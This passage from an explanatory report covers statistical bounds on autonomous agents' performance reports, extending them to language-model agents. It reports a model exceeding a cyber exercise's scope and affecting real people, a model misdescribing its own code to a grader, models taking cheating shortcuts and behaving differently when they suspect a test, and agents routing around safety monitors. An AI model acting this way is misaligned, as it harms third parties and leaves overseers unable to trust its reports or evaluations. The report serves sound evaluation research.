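The solver score relies on a surrogate's prediction of what a trusted solver would achieve, so the error in that prediction needs a bound too.

Conformal prediction can bound the error in the surrogate's predicted average reward, using road networks in place of calibration runs. The engineers keep 99 networks out of the surrogate's training, run the trusted solver on each, and compare its average reward with the surrogate's prediction. The 95th smallest of the 99 errors is a 95% margin for a new network of the same kind.

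In the earlier example, the truck's own policy averaged 400, the surrogate predicted 600 for the trusted solver, and the solver score was 0.81. If the margin is 150, the trusted solver's average could be from 450 to 750, and the solver score would fall from 0.98 to 0.61 across that range. A complete bound would also need margins for the predicted spread and for the truck's own simulated results.

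This guarantee holds on average over networks like those in the calibration set. It doesn't apply if someone calibrates the surrogate on small towns and then sends the truck to a city, although the solver score is most useful in that case.

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an alternative that needs no surrogate, for an agent that improves its policy while acting. Before each run, the agent uses its data so far to compute an optimistic estimate of the best achievable average reward and a pessimistic estimate of its current policy's average reward. If these are 620 and 560, the agent certifies that its policy's average reward is at most 60 below the best achievable. With probability 1 − δ, the certificates are correct for *every* run, however many there are.

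*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates as a natural way to decide when to deploy a policy, because an operator can wait until the gap is small enough. When used to assess solver quality, certificates would compare the truck's policy with the true optimum instead of with a solver that someone has decided to trust.

Dann and colleagues tested certificates on a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps per run. Halfway through 4 million runs, they changed the conditions the agent faced. Its performance dropped suddenly, and the certificates widened in response. Across the experiment, the certified gap and the true gap had a correlation of 0.94. Certificates can give a good warning of trouble, although the certified gap may still be far from the true one despite the high correlation.

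Certificates are unlikely to be practical for a large road network. Another of their algorithms has a proven limit on how many runs can have a certified gap above a chosen size. For 10,000 states, five actions, 20 steps and a gap of 5% of the maximum reward, that limit is about 4 trillion runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The certificates also concern average reward, so a small gap does not rule out a higher capture risk.

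### One confidence level for several factors

If the outcome and solver scores share a total error allowance of 5%, each can have 2.5%. The DKW band for 1,000 runs then widens only slightly, from ±0.043 to ±0.047. With 1% for each of five factors, it would be ±0.051, and the lower limit on the outcome score in the 100-point example would be 0.17 instead of 0.22.

An unequal split is sometimes better. SureSim's two-stage version divides its error allowance between the simulated average and the correction from paired tests. Badithela and colleagues give about 90% to the correction, because real tests are scarce and more simulation can make up for the simulated average's small share.

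### Reports on many tasks

If a truck reports a 95% confidence bound for each of 1,000 deliveries, up to 50 of the bounds could be wrong on average. The dispatcher will also approve the deliveries with the best reports, rather than a random selection.

Suppose 900 of the deliveries have a capture risk just over 2%, and the other 100 have a risk of 0.5%. The truck simulates each delivery 149 times and reports "at most 2%" if there are no captures. About 45 of the higher-risk deliveries pass, along with about 47 of the lower-risk ones. Nearly half of the approved deliveries are therefore over the 2% limit, even though the test is sound.

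The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tasks. Each delivery then needs 491 clean runs instead of 149, and the chance that even one bad delivery passes is at most 5%. But only about nine of the 100 good deliveries would pass this test. To approve more of them, the operator would have to allow some captures and simulate many more runs. A less strict aim is to limit the expected share of bad deliveries among those approved, which statisticians call the false discovery rate.

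If the number of tasks is unknown, the truck can give each new task a smaller share of the 5%. A standard choice is a share proportional to 1/k² for the kth task. The 1,000th delivery then needs 857 clean runs, so simulation remains practical even for an open-ended series of reports.

None of these corrections helps with an error that all the reports share, such as a simulator that leaves out ambushes.

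### Factors that resist a bound

To bound the model's quality, the operator needs enough records from the real system to set an upper limit on the model's error. In the earlier example, that took almost 30,000 real steps, even though only one kind of error was possible. A statistical test that finds no difference between the model and the records is not enough, because it may have too little data to detect one.

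Past experience is easier to bound if earlier deliveries took place under the same conditions, because the operator can count their failures. Usually, someone has to judge which deliveries are similar enough to include. For example, another company's trucks may have faced the same gang but used a different planner. A confidence level does not cover the risk of misjudging how much that difference matters.

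The hardest factor is alignment with the user's intent. Israelsen and colleagues divide it into correctness (whether the model ranks outcomes as the user would) and coverage (whether it includes everything relevant to the task).

An operator could partly bound the correctness of the truck's reward function by asking the dispatcher to compare 149 randomly chosen pairs of outcomes. If the reward function matches the dispatcher's ranking on every pair, then with 95% confidence it differs on at most 2% of pairs drawn the same way. This bound may not hold for the outcomes the planner chooses, because the planner searches for high rewards instead of sampling at random. If the reward function has a loophole, the planner may steer towards outcomes that the function ranks wrongly, however rare they are in a random sample.

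Coverage is harder to bound because there is nothing to sample. If the descriptions of outcomes never mention pedestrians, comparing outcomes will never reveal that the dispatcher wants the truck to avoid hitting them. Many different models can also describe the same task equally well, so comparing the truck's model with one correct version would not measure coverage either. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can. A truck should therefore report alignment separately, without a confidence level, and not average it into a bounded total.

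### Calibration and bounds

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which concerns robots that assess their own performance, defines confidence calibration as agreement between reported confidence and how often the reports are correct. Calibration describes a set of reports, whereas a bound limits the risk of error in a particular claim.

A calibrated report can still be badly wrong in fog, like the conformal margin in the earlier example. Bounding the risk in fog would require a separate claim, supported by enough foggy runs.

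Conversely, a good bound is usually badly calibrated. If a truck succeeds 99.5% of the time and reports "at least 98%", the report is correct, and 98% is below the true success rate by design. A dispatcher who reads 98% as a forecast will expect a 2% capture rate, four times the actual one, and may cancel deliveries unnecessarily.

Calibrated forecasts may serve a company well if it makes thousands of routine deliveries and can absorb an occasional loss, but someone deciding whether a truck meets a 2% limit needs the bound. Reporting both seems sensible, for example "99.5% expected, at least 98% with 95% confidence".

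### Would the bounds help a supervisor?

These ranges may be too wide to be useful. A score between 0.22 and 0.81 could describe a mediocre truck or a very good one, and a dispatcher may well ignore it. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error, and 10,000 runs narrow the range to between 0.41 and 0.59. This may be difficult for a truck that plans with Monte Carlo tree search, because every simulated step then requires its own search. But the dispatcher may not need a narrow range. If the rule is to approve any delivery with a score above 0.2, a lower limit of 0.22 is enough.

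Width that comes from model error is harder to remove, but it is still worth reporting. If a truck reports only a score of 0.5 when its simulator allows anything from 0.18 to 0.87, the operator can't see the main reason for doubt. The report could state how much of the range comes from each source, which would help the operator choose between more computing and more real trials.

The more serious objection is that the bounds, like the scores, rest on the agent's own model. If that model is bad, a confidence interval around the score could do harm by making the score look as if someone had checked it. This objection seems decisive against bounds that cover only sampling error, so a dispatcher should not see them presented as limits on real risk. Paired real trials partly answer the objection, but only for conditions like those in the trials.

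An agent's incentives can also distort its confidence reports. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers agents that must report their confidence before acting. A gate uses the report to approve or block the action, and the agent earns more reward the more it acts alone. The paper proves that such a system cannot maximise performance, keep its reports calibrated and retain full autonomy at once, because overstating confidence can earn the agent more reward.

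FaMSeC is less exposed to this problem because a fixed formula computes the outcome score, and the agent does not use that score to choose its policy. An operator could go further and have a separate program run the simulations and calculate the bounds. The agent could then improve its report only by changing its policy or its model, and the operator could check the model against real deliveries.

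## Do these methods extend to agents built on language models?

A language-model agent works through a task in steps. At each step, a large language model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then chooses an action such as running a program, searching the web or moving a robot's arm. The model has the same role as the truck's policy. It usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can differ.

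Methods that only count failures don't require knowledge of a system's internals, so they work for an agent built on a language model as they do for the truck. Before testing, the operator has to choose the model version, its instructions and tools, the set of tasks, the environment and the definition of failure, and then keep them unchanged. If 299 independent runs produce no failures, the failure-free test supports an upper limit of 1% on the probability of failure per run, at 95% confidence.

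The operator can also put an interval around an observed failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of the runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that the model exceeds the scope in a run is 10% to 36%. The interval applies only to that exercise under the conditions tested, in which the model had internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

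Recognising a failure is harder than it was for the truck, where everyone can agree on what a capture is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of a later Anthropic model in which peralice at first mistook the automatic grader's reports of cheating for false alarms. The model had misdescribed its own code, claiming slightly different numbers from the ones it used. If a checker misses one failure in five, 299 runs that pass the check support an upper limit of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

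### A state too large to list

The methods that need a model of the system do much worse. An agent's next action can depend on any earlier part of the text, so the Markov property holds only if the state includes the whole text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), ten tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences, and agents often read many thousands of tokens. No model checker can list these states, and a barrier certificate would have to bound the average score after every possible text.

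Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that formally guarantees the safety of a language-model agent's plan over a whole task. They see writing formal requirements as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. If a requirement is mistranslated, a verifier would check the wrong requirement and might well report success.

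### The cost of a run

Sampling avoids the large state space but needs many runs, and language models make each run slow. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, using the Schelling model, a well-known simulation of segregation. People from two groups live on a grid, and those with too few similar neighbours move. In the modified version, one simulated person used a small language model to judge which neighbours were similar, based on sentences such as "Sky is beautiful".

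In both versions, 20 simulations were enough to estimate the share of satisfied people at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals no wider than 0.1. The two versions' results were statistically indistinguishable. All 20 simulations took about 2 seconds in the original version and 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours) in the modified one, because each modified simulation called the language model 61 times.

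At that speed, the 299 runs needed for a limit of 1% take 37 hours, and the 2,995 needed for 0.1% take more than 15 days. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but uses just as much computing. The model was also small and its job trivial. An agent that spends an hour on each task would need 299 hours for the 1% limit.

Blando and colleagues ran the language model on their own hardware, partly so that changes to an outside service could not affect the results. If a provider replaces a model that an operator uses over the internet, the earlier runs are evidence about a different system. In preliminary checks, the two smallest of four models sometimes got stuck and never produced a usable answer. An operator has to decide in advance how to count such runs, since leaving them out could hide failures.

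### What a clean sheet certifies

Testing whole tasks is especially wasteful when the agent almost never completes them, as is usual in dangerous-capability tests. These tests try to rule out the agent's *success* at something harmful, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators therefore divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one, much as importance splitting divides the path to a rare failure into levels. If every attempt fails, they have a "clean sheet".

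Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. They model the task as k milestones that the agent must pass in order, with B attempts in total. Each attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and a success moves the agent to the next milestone.

The result depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, it goes back to the start of the task. Under full retention, it loses only the current attempt and keeps every milestone it has passed. Checkpoints fall between the two, since the agent goes back to the last checkpoint it reached.

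Under full reset, the agent has to pass all k milestones in a row. The successful streak can end at any attempt from the kth to the Bth, so it has B − k + 1 possible positions, each with a probability of at most p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. By the union bound,

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

Under full retention, the k successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, so the number of possible positions is much larger:

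P(completion within B attempts) ≤ B!/(k!(B − k)!) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, we can rule out any set of success probabilities that would produce 40 failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four probabilities are equal. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 then gives p = 8.8%, so the product is at most about 0.00006.

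To keep the completion risk within 1%, the number of possible positions must therefore be no more than 166. Under full reset, this limit allows 169 attempts, which a computer-assisted proof extends to 185. Under full retention, four successes can be placed among ten attempts in 210 ways, so the counting bound allows only nine attempts, while an exact calculation allows ten. With a single checkpoint halfway through the task, the counting bound allows 20.

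Assuming the wrong rule can badly mislead an evaluator. If each milestone's true success probability were 8.8%, an agent that kept its progress would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

More testing also helps much less under full retention. With 20 failed attempts per milestone instead of ten, the certified budget rises from 169 to 2,427 under full reset, but only from 10 to 19 under full retention. Certifying a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test attempts under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. An agent with many attempts will almost certainly get through the short stretches between a task's checkpoints, so evaluators should use nearly all their tests on the longer stretches.

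The 40 failures come from a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the task's four milestones. Phuong and colleagues made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their own figures as conditional on the chain model, not as a verdict on those agents.

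### From prepared states to real use

The bound can hold even if the agent has a memory, changes its approach or receives help from a user. But at each milestone, the agent's chance of success must not exceed the chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it.

The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the situations it reaches by itself are easier than the prepared ones. In earlier work, Højmark and colleagues found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. The chain model also leaves out shortcuts, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that finds a way around a hard milestone.

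A hidden variable can break the assumption even if the agent never learns anything. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent keeps its progress. In 1% of campaigns, a hidden condition such as an unlocked account makes every attempt succeed, and in the other 99% every attempt fails. Tests that each start afresh will show a 1% success rate at both milestones, so the model gives a one-in-10,000 chance of completing the task in two attempts. The true chance is 1%, because an agent that passes the first milestone will always pass the second. The storms that affected a whole day's deliveries caused the same kind of dependence.

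Such a condition could also exist despite the 40 failures. If it held in 8.8% of campaigns, 40 fresh attempts would all fail 2.5% of the time, so these failures do not rule it out at 97.5% confidence. The agent would then complete all four milestones in four attempts with probability 8.8%, instead of 0.006%. Forty failed runs of the whole task would give the same 8.8% limit, so the entire advantage of testing by milestone comes from the transport assumption.

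Evaluators could partly check it by letting the agent continue from one milestone to the next and comparing its success rates with those from the prepared states. But they can't make this comparison if the agent never passes the first milestone.

### ProbGuard

Engineers can still use a small Markov chain if they describe the agent's situation with a few well-chosen facts. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to warn of likely violations while an agent is running. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. These three yes-or-no facts give at most eight states, and the method ignores everything else, including the text the language model has read.

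ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, or about 17%. The method adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the engineers have not ruled out, so a transition missing from the records keeps a small probability. (The TaxiNet analysis treated such transitions as impossible.)

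During a run, the monitor finds the current state and uses probabilistic model checking to calculate the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. If this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The method has a PAC guarantee, but the experiments do not meet its conditions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for the household tasks to be 95% confident that the calculated probability is within ten percentage points of the true one. They used 30 runs per task, and they say they aimed to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the model.

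Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states. A robot that lit the stove a minute ago may be much more likely to turn it off than one that lit it 50 steps ago and has since taken on other jobs, yet the model can assign both to the same state. The warnings also change the agent's behaviour, while the transition probabilities come from runs recorded before the warnings were introduced.

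The household tests used the language model GPT-4o-mini. The table shows some of the results.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the warnings, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did under the 30% stopping rule, with half as many unsafe runs. But 14% is still a high failure rate, and in the only setting that came close to 2%, the agent completed about one task in ten.

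Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 70%, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 30% it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, too late for a human driver to act on.

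Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee that an agent will do its job safely. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication.

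### Users who adapt

People who use a language-model agent may look for inputs that make it fail, so the inputs it receives in use may differ from those in the tests.

Suppose an agent always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others. It has a 74% chance of passing a test of 299 random requests, and the resulting claim, that it fails on at most 1% of such requests, is true. But a user who finds one of the bad requests can make the agent fail every time. When the user chooses the requests, as the dispatcher could choose the truck's route, the relevant figure is the highest failure probability over all the user's choices, and random tests bound only the average.

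Some users persistently try to get around a model's safeguards. According to the UK government, AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The safeguards are improving, though, and the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

One response is to include the user in the system under test. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, generate whole conversations from a Markov chain over possible questions and compute binomial confidence intervals for the probability of a catastrophic answer. An operator could likewise run a fixed attack program and bound its success rate. Both bounds are valid for the kind of user simulated, but a more inventive attacker can cause failures more often than they allow.

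### Models that recognise tests

The agent itself may also behave differently in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Considering that it might be in a test sometimes seems to change what a model does, though it does not have to. In a test environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt of Claude Fable 5.2 stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment over a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

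More runs with the extra line would only narrow the interval around 7%. Even the 34% may not be the rate in ordinary use, since the model could have suspected a test without being told.

Correcting for this requires knowing how much test awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic scored test awareness as shaping a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. An evaluator could discard the affected runs, but at a rate of 43%, it would take about 525 runs to get 299 usable ones. The usable runs also might not be representative, because a model may be least suspicious on the most harmless tasks.

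Making tests more like real use is a better approach. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, along with monitoring the models its staff use. Realistic tests can still miss serious problems for other reasons. After the AISI incident, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

Records of actual use come from the right distribution, at least until the users or the model change. But they are available only after release, when a failure may already have done harm, and someone still has to find the failures in them.
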